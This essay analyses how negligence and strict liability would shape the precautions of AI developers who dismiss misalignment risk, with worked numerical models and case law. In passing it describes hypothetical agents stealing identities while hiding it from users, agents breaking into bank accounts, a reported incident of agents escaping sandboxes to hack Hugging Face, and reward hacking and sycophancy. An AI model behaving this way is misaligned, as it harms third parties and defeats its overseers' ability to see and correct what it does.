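# Liability law as an incentive for AI developers who dismiss misalignment risk

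## Why a developer's beliefs matter to liability law

Liability law determines when someone who causes harm must pay for it. It compensates victims and gives people a reason to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for an accident will spend money to avoid one. Some legal scholars want to use this incentive to govern artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular to guard against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended.

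A company deciding how careful to be considers its expected payment, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. Suppose a court would award $1 billion for some harm that a $5 million safety test would prevent. A developer that puts the chance of the harm at 1 in 100 expects to pay $10 million and buys the test. A developer that puts it at 1 in a million expects to pay $1,000 and doesn't. The true danger may be the same in both cases, but each developer acts on its believed probability, which is its own estimate of the chance of harm. Some AI developers, called dismissive developers here, put the chance of serious harm from misalignment at or near zero. Liability is hard to use as an incentive for them because they don't expect to have to pay.

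### Legal terms

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. If an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) wipes the records of a hospital that never dealt with the agent's developer, the hospital's lawsuit against the developer is a tort suit.

The hospital is also a third party, meaning someone harmed by an AI system who did not make, buy or use it. Unhappy customers can go to a competitor, but third parties have no such leverage, so the law matters more to them. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives a fuller example, in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals strangers' identities because that is the easiest way to make money, and it hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice.

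Whether those strangers can collect from the developer depends on the fault standard. Under negligence, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In practice, they must identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, such as a test that other large developers run before release and this one skipped. If the developer ran all the usual tests, the victims will probably get nothing from it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system caused, however careful the developer was. Courts mostly keep strict liability for unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for general readers, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that building frontier AI systems belongs in the same group.

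Compensatory damages equal the harm the victim suffered, which here is the stolen money and the cost of sorting out the stolen identity. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. Under current American law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so the phishing victims would need something like proof that the developer had watched the agent steal identities in testing and released it anyway.

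### The standard accident model

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, sets out economists' simple model of how liability affects behaviour. An injurer, here a developer, spends an amount x on precaution, which includes any costly step that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as delaying or cancelling a release. An accident causing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The social goal is to minimise the total cost, x + p(x)h, rather than to eliminate accidents, because beyond some point extra precaution costs more than the harm it prevents.

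Take some invented figures for a harm of $100 million:

| Spending on precaution, x | Chance of harm, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)h | Total cost, x + p(x)h |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 3% | $3 million | $5 million |
| $5 million | 1% | $1 million | $6 million |

The best choice is to spend $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the precaution and any harm, so the last column is also its own expected cost. Self-interest therefore leads it to spend $2 million.

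A negligence rule leads to the same choice. Suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at $2 million. A developer who spends that much owes nothing if an accident happens, so its total cost is $2 million. Spending $5 million would bring no further benefit, and spending nothing would expose it to an expected bill of $10 million, so it again picks $2 million. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with first proving, in 1973, that both rules lead injurers to take the right level of care.

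The proof assumes that damages equal the harm and that the injurer can pay them. It also assumes that everyone works from the same p(x), and this is where dismissive developers cause trouble. Shavell points out that the two rules ask different things of a court. Under strict liability a judge needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence the court must also work out the best level of care and find out how much care the defendant took. Strict liability looks cheaper to run for this reason, but the saving comes from leaving the whole estimate of p(x) to the developer. If the developer's estimate is wrong, nobody else's takes its place at the moment of decision. (Economists have formal models of mistaken beliefs, which keep the rest of this apparatus and change only that assumption.)

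### Who dismisses misalignment risk, and why

A developer may believe the probability of harm is near zero because it thinks the harm is impossible, because it thinks the harm is possible but very unlikely, or because it expects somebody to fix the problem before it matters. People mix these beliefs, but the distinction is useful because financial incentives affect each one differently.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0% and urged governments to use existing laws instead of new AI regulation (Revell, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, 2026). Those existing laws include tort law, so Huang's preference would mean relying more on an incentive whose effect depends on the developer's own forecast of the risk.

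Yann LeCun goes further and dismisses the risk without tying his view to a date. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing a different kind of AI system. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule over people.

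In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun has "no question" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. But he expects that "we will still be their boss" because people will go on choosing what the machines work on, which is close to assuming the point in dispute. His position depends more on his claim that the day is far off, and events could prove that claim wrong. In May 2026, he described current AI as "still not very good at reasoning" (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, Axios, 2026). By October, in Seoul, he was describing current AI as a replay of existing human knowledge, but made an exception for mathematics and software.

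A developer who believes the harm is impossible takes its probability, p(x), to be zero at every level of spending, so the size of the award makes no difference. A large enough award still influences a developer who thinks the harm is very unlikely, because that developer assigns it a small positive probability.

The clearest case that misalignment risk is remote comes from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, its founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), accept that today's AI systems could "logically" be hiding malicious motives behind friendly behaviour. But they argue that we shouldn't believe this without specific evidence, just as we shouldn't believe without evidence that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They point out that millions of people use these systems every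 day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They also think training gives developers finer control than critics believe, because it adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, whereas evolution could shape human motives only through the genome.

This argument is serious, but it is stronger against its target, the prediction of near-certain extinction, than as a reason to ignore smaller harms. Barnett and colleagues themselves list sycophancy and reward hacking (a system gaming the measure of its success) among the plausible future risks, because existing systems already show both.

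In its safety framework, Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, describes studies of catastrophic capabilities, including autonomy and self-replication, as immature in method and often lacking a clear account of how the harm would come about. It therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Cohere does not call the other risks unreal, and its list of deployment risks includes "excessive agency". But its test for launching a model is that evaluations show no significant regression from the previous one. A danger that nobody can yet measure plays no part in that test, so it affects the release decision no more than a danger with zero probability would.

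The view that developers will fix misalignment is probably the most common, and the easiest to sympathise with. Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, watching them fail and improving the next version. Barnett and colleagues expect the same of AI. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them. Kumar, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*, reports Huang's similar view that companies can manage the risks if they make products secure before release. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, promises systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

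LeCun applies this thinking to accidents that have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his explanation that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, the owner of a hacked computer has still suffered a loss, and the developer could have prevented it. A developer who dismisses misalignment risk but believes sandboxes can leak has a reason to pay for better ones, and liability strengthens that reason. It does not address harms that better sandboxes would not stop. Patching after release is also limited, because it depends on early failures being small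 and visible, and some third party has to suffer them.

Others in the industry give very different estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Nobody could sue over extinction, so neither Hubinger's figure nor Huang's forecasts damages. But the two differ so much that lawmakers can assume little about what a developer believes.

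Public statements are also imperfect evidence of private belief. LeCun told Axios that the heads of the leading AI companies have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. But LeCun is selling an alternative to those companies' models, and Huang sells the chips that many developers train on. A developer's spending on precaution would be better evidence of its beliefs than its chief executive's statements to reporters.

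### Weil's claim and Filan's challenge

Weil argues that liability has an advantage over regulation when opinion is this divided. A regulator who writes safety rules in advance has to decide how large the risk is and what cost is worth bearing to reduce it, and legislators have to agree. An agency that approves each product before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, must tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree. Liability doesn't require this consensus because courts assign it afterwards, when a particular person has suffered a particular injury, and developers pay more if their systems do more harm. The developers, who know most about their own systems, decide what precautions to take.

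This argument is a persuasive answer to disagreement among legislators. A senator who thinks misalignment is a fantasy has little reason to oppose strict liability, since on that view developers will never have to pay damages. But developers disagree about the risk too. Liability leaves the company, rather than the legislature, to forecast the risk, and the company's forecast may be wrong.

Daniel Filan had raised this difficulty with Weil in April 2024 on AXRP, the AI safety research podcast Filan hosts, in the episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Filan said that Weil's proposal seems to assume companies that "basically know what's up". Such companies understand the danger but neglect it because most of the harm would fall on other people. If companies have instead misjudged the danger, making them pay for other people's losses addresses the wrong problem.

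Weil replied with an example of the first kind, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making its developer $100 billion. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. Filan had mentioned that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them is an expected loss of $80 billion. Because this exceeds the expected gain, a rule that made the company bear the whole expected loss would stop it from going ahead, but only if the company believed the one-in-a-million estimate. A developer who thinks the risk is zero expects a $50 billion gain and no loss, regardless of who would be liable.

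Filan noted that many people put the overall chance of catastrophe from AI above 10%, and argued that a company that understood those odds would hold back for its own sake. He asked how anyone could then tell how much of the danger comes from bad incentives and how much from bad judgment. Weil called this "a fair critique". He said the proposal would make people at Anthropic, and some at OpenAI and DeepMind, more careful because they already take the risk seriously. But he said LeCun, who was then at Meta, "doesn't believe in x-risk really" (existential risk) and so would not worry much about being liable for it. Weil accepted that the objection holds if liability is the only part of the scheme, and relied on compulsory insurance to address it, since insurers would judge the risk more cautiously.

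The example is out of date, because LeCun has left Meta and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now covers loss of control as a catastrophic risk. The concession would apply equally to AMI Labs, or to any other developer whose leaders share LeCun's view.

Weil said that no policy short of an outright ban will solve the problem of a company releasing a system that looks safe given everything anyone could know, but isn't. The case of a dismissive developer is different, because its system may look safe to the developer but dangerous to many informed people outside the company.

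## Working out what a dismissive developer will do under each rule

Suppose an AI system could cause $10 billion of harm to third parties. The true probability of that harm is 1%, and a $20 million precaution, such as several more months of testing before release, would cut it to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million. That $50 million reduction is more than the precaution costs, so the developer ought to take it.

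The developer's actual choice depends on how probable it believes the harm is. For simplicity, the example assumes that the developer is wrong only about the size of the risk and agrees that the precaution would halve it, whatever its size. It also assumes that damages equal the harm and that the developer can afford to pay them.

Under strict liability, the precaution only halves the developer's expected liability, because half of the risk remains. A developer who believes the probability is 0.4% expects to pay $40 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. The $20 million saving equals the cost of the precaution, so a developer who believes the probability is lower than 0.4% skips it.

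Under negligence, a court that compared the $20 million cost with the $50 million benefit would decide that reasonable care required the precaution. A developer who took it would owe nothing, even if the harm happened anyway. Taking the precaution therefore eliminates the developer's entire expected liability, so it is worth taking if the developer believes the probability of harm is at least 0.2%.

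| Believed probability without the precaution | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does the developer spend $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the truth) | $50 million | $100 million | Yes, under both rules |
| 0.4% | $20 million | $40 million | Yes, but only just under strict liability |
| 0.3% | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $10 million | No |
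| 0.001% | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | No |

Negligence does better here because a developer has no liability once it complies. This matters more when the precaution is less effective. If a $5 million precaution removed only a tenth of the risk, it would still prevent $10 million in expected harm at the true probability. Under strict liability, a developer would take it only if it believed the risk was at least 0.5%, but under negligence a belief of 0.05% would be enough. The two thresholds would be the same for a precaution that removed the whole risk.

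Neither rule gives a developer reason to take the precaution if its believed probability is a thousandth of the true one. Under strict liability, a developer that believes the probability is 0.001% expects to save $50,000 by spending $20 million. Damages would have to be $4 trillion, or 400 times the harm, for the precaution to seem worthwhile, and $2 trillion under negligence. Each tenfold drop in the believed probability raises the required damages tenfold, and at zero no award is large enough.

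### Paying only for the harm that carelessness caused

The advantage of negligence depends on the law of causation. In the table, a developer who skips the precaution pays for any harm that follows, including harm that would have happened anyway. Economists often make this assumption in their models, but Ben-Shahar (1997), in the encyclopedia entry *Causation and Forseeability*, explains why it fits neither the law nor good incentive design.

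In an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, a stadium owner who should build a 10-foot fence builds a 9-foot one. The owner should pay only for harm from balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet high, because the proper fence would have stopped them. A ball that crosses above 10 feet would have hit somebody even with the proper fence.

In the AI example, half of the expected harm would occur even with the precaution, like the ball that clears 10 feet. If courts hold a careless developer liable only for the other half, its expected liability from skipping the precaution is $10 billion times half the probability it assigns to the harm. Taking the precaution would save it the same amount under strict liability, so the threshold for taking it goes back up to 0.4%.

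A careless developer might even owe nothing, because in an ordinary civil case the victim has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. A precaution that halves the risk would have prevented the accident with a probability of exactly 50%, which isn't enough unless the victims have other evidence, such as logs of how the accident unfolded. Negligence therefore gives the sceptical developer a stronger incentive only if courts are lenient to victims on proof of causation.

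### When both sides have reasonable beliefs

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer is wrong about the risk and everyone else is right. With a new technology, there may be no way to tell who is right. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, therefore does not assume a single true probability of harm. At precaution level x, the injurer believes the probability is p_I(x) and the victim believes it is p_V(x). Both beliefs fit the available evidence, and each side knows that the other disagrees. One of his examples is the self-driving car, which by one estimate would have to be driven billions of miles to demonstrate its safety.

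Let c(x) be the cost of precaution and d the damages. Under strict liability, the injurer minimises c(x) + p_I(x)d, so it adds precaution until

c′(x) = −p_I′(x)d.

The left side is the cost of slightly more precaution, and the right side is the liability that the injurer thinks it would avoid. The victim's belief doesn't appear. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard of care leaves the victim to bear any remaining harm, h. Franzoni argues that the court should therefore set the standard using the victim's belief:

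c′(x) = −p_V′(x)h.

Precaution follows the injurer's view of the risk under the first rule and the victim's view under the second, provided that the injurer complies.

Both equations contain the slope of the probability, which is how fast it falls as precaution rises. Two people can disagree about how dangerous a system is and still agree on what another month of testing would achieve, so Franzoni separates optimism about the risk from optimism about precautions. A dismissive developer can't be very optimistic about precautions, because it can't expect them to remove more risk than it thinks exists. If it puts the risk at 0.001%, it can expect the precaution to remove at most 0.001 percentage points. Victims who hold the true belief in the example think the precaution removes half a percentage point.

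Franzoni's main result is about which rule is efficient, meaning the one that injurer and victim would choose together in advance, each judging by its own beliefs. They would choose strict liability with damages above the harm if the injurer always thinks harm less likely than the victim does, and negligence if the injurer is the more worried party.

In the model, much of the gain from setting higher damages for dismissive developers comes from moving risk to whoever fears it less, rather than from making developers more careful. Suppose the developer promises victims an extra $10 billion if the harm happens. Victims who put the chance at 1% value the promise at $100 million, while a developer who puts it at 0.001% expects it to cost $100,000. Both sides therefore like the deal even if no one takes any extra precaution. Franzoni compares the extra damages to a lottery ticket that is worth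 more to the victim than it costs the injurer.

By the same logic, once damages exceed the harm, an accident leaves the victim better off, so further precaution makes the victim worse off by reducing the chance of a payout. Franzoni's best level of damages balances this loss against the gain from shifting risk, whereas a rule designed to prevent accidents would not count fewer accidents as a cost.

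Higher damages do raise precaution in his model, and his appendix gives the rate:

dx/dd = −p_I′(x) / (c″(x) + p_I″(x)d).

The numerator is the injurer's own view of how much precaution helps. It is close to zero for a developer who thinks precaution makes almost no difference, so raising damages barely changes what that developer does. Damages could be efficient in Franzoni's sense and still leave the true danger almost unchanged. Franzoni assumes that neither side is mistaken, so his result doesn't show that larger damages correct a mistaken injurer, and he doesn't claim that it does.

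He also assumes that lawmakers can find out what each side believes and that nobody can manipulate those beliefs. If a developer faced higher damages for sounding more optimistic, it would have a reason to sound worried.

Economists also question agreements that depend on incompatible beliefs. Two litigants who each feel sure of winning will prefer a trial to a settlement, though at least one of them is wrong. Franzoni tests his results against a stricter standard, which requires at least one belief that both sides could share and still gain. Switching between negligence and strict liability with ordinary damages meets this standard. Raising damages above the harm also meets it if this does not increase precaution spending too much. But the shared belief he uses is extreme. It assumes that harm is certain at the old level of precaution and that its probability falls to the victim's estimate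 at the new one. Hardly anyone would believe this about a modest increase in testing.

Franzoni mentions AI once, in his closing remarks. He suggests that consumers may reasonably be sceptical of new products in AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and that strict liability with damages greater than the harm would then benefit both consumers and industry. Consumers can pay for the extra protection through the product's price. Third parties have no contract with the developer, so for them this bargain is only hypothetical.

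### The developer who would rather break the standard

Franzoni's account of negligence applies only if the injurer complies with the standard, and he notes that a sufficiently optimistic injurer won't. The injurer compares the cost of complying with the expected cost of ignoring the standard and paying for any harm. In the $10 billion example, a developer that believes the risk is 0.1% would have to spend $20 million to comply, but expects to pay $10 million in damages if it doesn't, so it prefers to be negligent.

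A dismissive developer skips the precaution under both rules and owes full damages if harm occurs, though under negligence the victims must also prove carelessness. The more demanding standard that the victims' beliefs would justify has no effect on the developer.

Franzoni says that a lawmaker can ignore this possibility, because strict liability is the better rule whenever the injurer prefers to be negligent. He reaches this conclusion by adding up the losses that the developer and the victims expect, which are much lower here under strict liability. Under strict liability with ordinary damages, the developer expects to lose $10 million and the victims, who would be fully compensated, expect to lose nothing, so the combined loss is $10 million. Under negligence with a compliant developer, the precaution costs $20 million and the victims expect to bear $50 million of harm, so the combined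 loss is $70 million.

But the $10 million comes from the developer's belief that the risk is 0.1%. At the true probability of 1%, the expected cost without the precaution is $100 million, more than the $70 million under compliance. Franzoni's accounting is appropriate when the two beliefs are equally respectable, but if the developer is simply wrong, the developer's error is counted as a saving.

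### Rounding small risks down to zero

A developer may judge large risks accurately and misjudge only small ones. In 2003, the legal scholar Eric Posner analysed people who treat a small enough probability as zero. He modelled the probability of harm as p(x) = 1/x², which falls quickly at first and then more slowly as care, x, increases.

This can lead to too much care as well as too little, as an example with invented numbers shows. If x is in millions of dollars and the injurer treats any probability of 1% or less as zero, the risk seems to vanish once the injurer has spent $10 million, since 1/10² is 1%. The true total cost, x + h/x², is lowest when x is the cube root of 2h.

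| Harm | Best spending on care | What the injurer spends under strict liability | True total cost at the best level | True total cost at the level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5.8 million | $5.8 million | $8.8 million | $8.8 million |
| $250 million | $7.9 million | $10 million | $11.9 million | $12.5 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $50 million |

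With a harm of $100 million, the injurer takes the right amount of care, because making the risk seem to disappear would cost $10 million, more than the $8.8 million total cost at the best level of care. With a harm of $250 million, the total cost at the best level is $11.9 million, so the injurer spends too much, choosing to pay $10 million for what it sees as complete safety. With a harm of $4 billion, the injurer spends too little, because it stops seeing any risk well before it reaches the best level. With these figures, the injurer takes the right amount of care for harms up to about $148 million, too much for harms between that and $500 million, and too little for larger harms.

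Negligence removes the excess spending in the middle region, because an injurer who has spent the required $7.9 million on care owes nothing and has no reason to spend more. It does not help in the last region, where the court would require $20 million of care. The injurer there believes the first $10 million eliminates the risk, and so does not expect to be held liable for spending less than the court requires.

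Posner also found that people who make this mistake engage in too much of the risky activity under both rules. In the last row of the table, the injurer spends $10 million on care for each release of the system and expects to pay nothing in liability. It will go ahead with any release that earns more than $10 million, though the true cost is $50 million. Strict liability normally discourages activities that are not worth their full cost because the injurer has to pay for all the harm, but this doesn't work if the injurer thinks there is no harm left to pay for.

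This fits a developer who thinks routine safety testing removes the danger. Such a developer has a real safety budget and pays for the tests willingly. It may even overspend on one more round that seems to settle the matter, but it takes no further precautions after that. If its usual tests bring the true risk down to 1% and it believes they bring it to zero, it will see the $20 million precaution in the first example as money spent on a problem it has already solved.

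### Optimists who distrust their estimates or overrate themselves

In a 2007 paper, the legal scholar Joshua Teitelbaum modelled injurers who have an estimate of the risk but don't fully trust it, which economists call ambiguity. The injurer gives some weight to the estimate and the rest to the best or the worst possible outcome, depending on temperament. An optimist puts more weight on the best outcome, no accident, and so takes less care.

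In the $10 billion example, a developer might have the correct estimate of 1% but give it only 40% of the weight, with the other 60% on nothing going wrong. It then acts as though the probability were 0.4%, the lowest figure at which strict liability still works. Under negligence, it could give its estimate as little as 20% of the weight and still comply. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, say that the two rules usually do equally well, but that negligence does better under ambiguity.

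This version of optimism describes a developer who has read the risk estimates and has no particular objection to them, but plans as if everything will be fine. That may be more common than sincere belief in a figure like 0.001%. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, but the law does not need to distinguish them because they lead to the same decision.

Optimism can also come from a flattering view of oneself. *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors* (Luppi and Parisi, 2013) models two biases together in tortfeasors (people who commit torts). Under the better-than-average effect, people think they are more skilled or careful than others and so misjudge their own risk. The blind spot bias stops them from fully correcting this error, because they think such biases mainly affect other people. A developer with both biases could accept that misaligned systems are dangerous in general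 but believe that its own are an exception.

Luppi and Parisi concluded, in what they call a surprising result, that the best way to deal with optimism may be to "forgive" it by shielding the optimist from liability. The working paper limited this to "some circumstances", but the published version, *Optimal liability for optimistic tortfeasors* (2016), said that it may often be the most effective correction. The published version also found that comparative negligence does better than contributory negligence when people are optimistic, although the two rules give unbiased people equivalent incentives. A careless victim recovers a reduced amount under comparative negligence and nothing under contributory negligence.

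The model includes victims who can take precautions. Forgiveness plausibly helps there because a victim who must bear the loss has more reason to avoid it, which is useful if the injurer isn't responding to liability anyway. A hospital that uses an AI agent, or just has records online, can keep offline backups. But most strangers to an AI system can do very little to protect themselves from it and may not know it exists. Shielding the developer from liability would then remove the developer's weak incentive to take care without giving victims a useful one. Forgiveness might make sense for accidents between a developer and a well-informed business customer, but it is a poor fit for accidents that harm third parties.

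In all of these models, the effect of a liability rule depends on the injurer's own view of the danger, and in several, negligence seems to work better when the injurer misjudges that danger moderately. The recommendations conflict, though. Franzoni favours strict liability with high damages for optimistic injurers, Teitelbaum leans towards negligence, and Luppi and Parisi sometimes prefer no liability at all.

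The disagreement is largely about what counts as a good outcome. Franzoni judges each party's losses by that party's own beliefs, whereas Luppi and Parisi treat optimism as a bias for the law to correct. Someone who thinks informed people can reasonably disagree about misalignment has grounds to use Franzoni's approach, and so to favour high damages as insurance for those who fear it. Someone whose aim is fewer accidents should give more weight to the thresholds in the first table, because we can learn little about accidents from Franzoni's result.

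### Whether liability gives a reason to investigate

Even if liability can't persuade a sceptical developer to take an expensive precaution, it might persuade the developer to find out whether one is necessary. Shavell studied this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) and in a companion paper with Louis Kaplow. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises both papers, which found that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the socially best amount of information. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence gives injurers too strong an incentive to learn, because those who discover what care the law requires can provide it and escape liability. Shavell's own paper found that the result depends on which version of negligence applies.

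A variant of the $10 billion example shows what this means for a dismissive developer. The system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, the chance of harm is 2%, and the $20 million precaution cuts it to 1%. If it is safe, there is no chance of harm. The overall chance of harm without the precaution is still 1%. Before release, the developer can commission a study that will show which kind of system it has.

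A developer that thinks there is only a 5% chance that the system is dangerous puts the probability of harm at 0.1%, so it would not buy the precaution under either rule. But it can see that a study might change its mind. Under strict liability, if the developer learned that the system is dangerous, it would spend $20 million on the precaution to avoid $100 million of expected liability, a gain of $80 million. Since the developer sees a 5% chance of that gain, the study is worth $4 million to it. Under negligence, the precaution would remove all $200 million of expected liability, a gain of $180 million, so the study is worth $9 million.

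| Believed chance that the system is dangerous | Believed probability of harm | Most the developer would pay for the study under strict liability | Most it would pay under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the truth) | 1% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 20% | 0.4% | $16 million | $16 million |
| 5% | 0.1% | $4 million | $9 million |
| 0.05% | 0.001% | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |

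The study is worth most to a developer that is nearly indifferent about buying the precaution, because the result is most likely to change its decision. It is also the only measure in this section that liability can get a fairly sceptical developer to pay for. If the study costs $1 million, it is worthwhile down to a believed probability of about 0.025% under strict liability and 0.011% under negligence, well below the 0.4% and 0.2% needed for the precaution itself. The incentive to learn that Kaplow and Shavell regard as excessive is welcome here, since it partly offsets the developer's scepticism.

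Strict liability loses its ideal properties when the developer's starting belief is wrong. At the true odds, informing a developer who would otherwise skip the precaution is worth $40 million to society. A developer who sees a 0.05% chance that the system is dangerous would pay $40,000 for that information, a thousandth of its value to society. One who sees no chance of danger would pay nothing, because it believes it already knows what the study will find.

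The example also assumes that the study gives a definite answer before release and that the developer will accept it. A developer that shares Cohere's view that such studies are immature will discount an alarming result. Because it expects to do this, it has less reason to commission the study.

Under negligence law, ignorance can lower the standard a developer has to meet if the court judges its care by what it actually knew, but ignorance is no protection if the court treats a failure to investigate as careless in itself. Shavell considered both rules that look only at the level of care and rules that also look at the decision to become informed. The second kind is clearly better for governing dismissive developers, since they are the most likely to see no need for a study. A report that warns of misalignment could also become the victims' best evidence that the developer acted recklessly,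 and a developer with a good lawyer will know this before it commissions one.

Insurance can weaken the incentive further. Bajtelsmit and Thistle considered injurers who dislike risk and can buy liability cover at a fair price. A company that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous can insure at a premium based on the average. Investigating is then a gamble, because a bad result would put the company in a group that pays higher premiums. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this classification risk, and they show that it can give information a negative value for the injurer, even when the information is free. Their earlier work found that information keeps its positive value if insurers can't tell who has investigated.

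The remaining case is a developer who assigns the harm a probability of exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, the usual rule for revising beliefs, no evidence can raise that probability. Chakravarty and colleagues use a different rule for people who discover a possibility they had left out. Under this rule, someone who learns that a known product can cause a known kind of injury assigns that injury a positive probability and reduces the probabilities of the outcomes they already thought possible by the same proportion.

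In Chakravarty and colleagues' model, the first lawsuit makes everyone aware that the harm can happen, whichever rule applies. Negligence has the further advantage that the court has to announce how much care it expects, and other injurers can infer the risk from that standard. A court that requires a $20 million precaution to halve the risk of a $10 billion harm must think the harm is at least 0.4% likely without it. Under strict liability, the court only orders payment, so injurers would have to spend their own resources to estimate the risk.

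For misalignment, this lesson comes late, because someone has to suffer a harm and win a case before anyone learns from it. The court also has to get the probability roughly right, with little more evidence than the developers had. The model is about people who had not thought of the danger, whereas the best-known sceptics about misalignment have considered it and rejected it. They can accept that a harm occurred and blame something other than misalignment, as LeCun did after the Hugging Face hack.

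## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

The Trump administration wants courts to handle AI harms mostly under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that this would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But few precedents show who pays when an AI agent goes wrong, or how careful its developer has to be. Anyone drafting a statute to fill this gap has to decide what a court should ask after an accident.

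*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a case in which a user tells an AI agent to make money and it breaks into strangers' bank accounts. Suppose the strangers sue the developer, and its chief executive testifies truthfully that nobody at the company thought an AI system would do such a thing. Under negligence, the court has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have acted differently, while under strict liability it mainly has to decide whether the developer's system caused the loss.

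### Why sincere disbelief is no defence

The chief executive's testimony doesn't help the company under either rule. An English court settled the point for negligence in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, and over several weeks people warned him that it could catch fire by itself. He said he would chance it. The haystack ignited, and the fire destroyed his neighbour Vaughan's cottages.

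Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his own best judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest order of intelligence. The court rejected this because a standard based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". It asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, and American courts still use roughly the same test.

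This objective standard prevents a dismissive developer from later using its low estimate of the risk as an excuse, but it can't make the developer expect a lawsuit, because the developer still acts on that estimate.

Courts expect a developer to act on what it knows about a danger, even if a reasonable developer would not have known it. But knowing less than a reasonable developer would does not lower the standard of care.

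A dismissive developer might argue instead that it ran the same tests as everyone else. The leading American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tug owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

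Industry custom therefore counts more heavily against a developer than for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a developer that follows them can still be found negligent if the industry as a whole is careless. Passing Cohere's no-regression test before launching a model would not be a complete defence, even if every other company used the same test.

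Hand could name exactly what the tugs lacked because radios were cheap, already on sale and obviously useful. But Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that stay safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability. A court will find it much harder to fault a developer for not inventing a better test than for skipping one that exists.

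The court would also need experts to explain what more the developer could have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that many of the best-qualified witnesses have close professional and social ties to the companies.

### Foreseeability when experts disagree

Victims suing for negligence also have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and expert disagreement helps the defendant here. A developer could call distinguished scientists to testify that they consider an AI takeover impossible.

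The jury in the bank case would not have to decide whether they are right. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than the exact way it came about. A harm can also be foreseeable but unlikely. A reasonable developer takes precautions against a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, even though it expects nothing to happen.

Past incidents weaken the defence further. Since the Hugging Face hack, it is hard for a developer to claim that it couldn't foresee an agent breaking into a stranger's computer. It doesn't matter much whether the developer blames misalignment or an insecure sandbox, because the kind of harm is the same. The defence remains strong for harms that haven't happened yet, which are the ones dismissive developers and their critics disagree about most.

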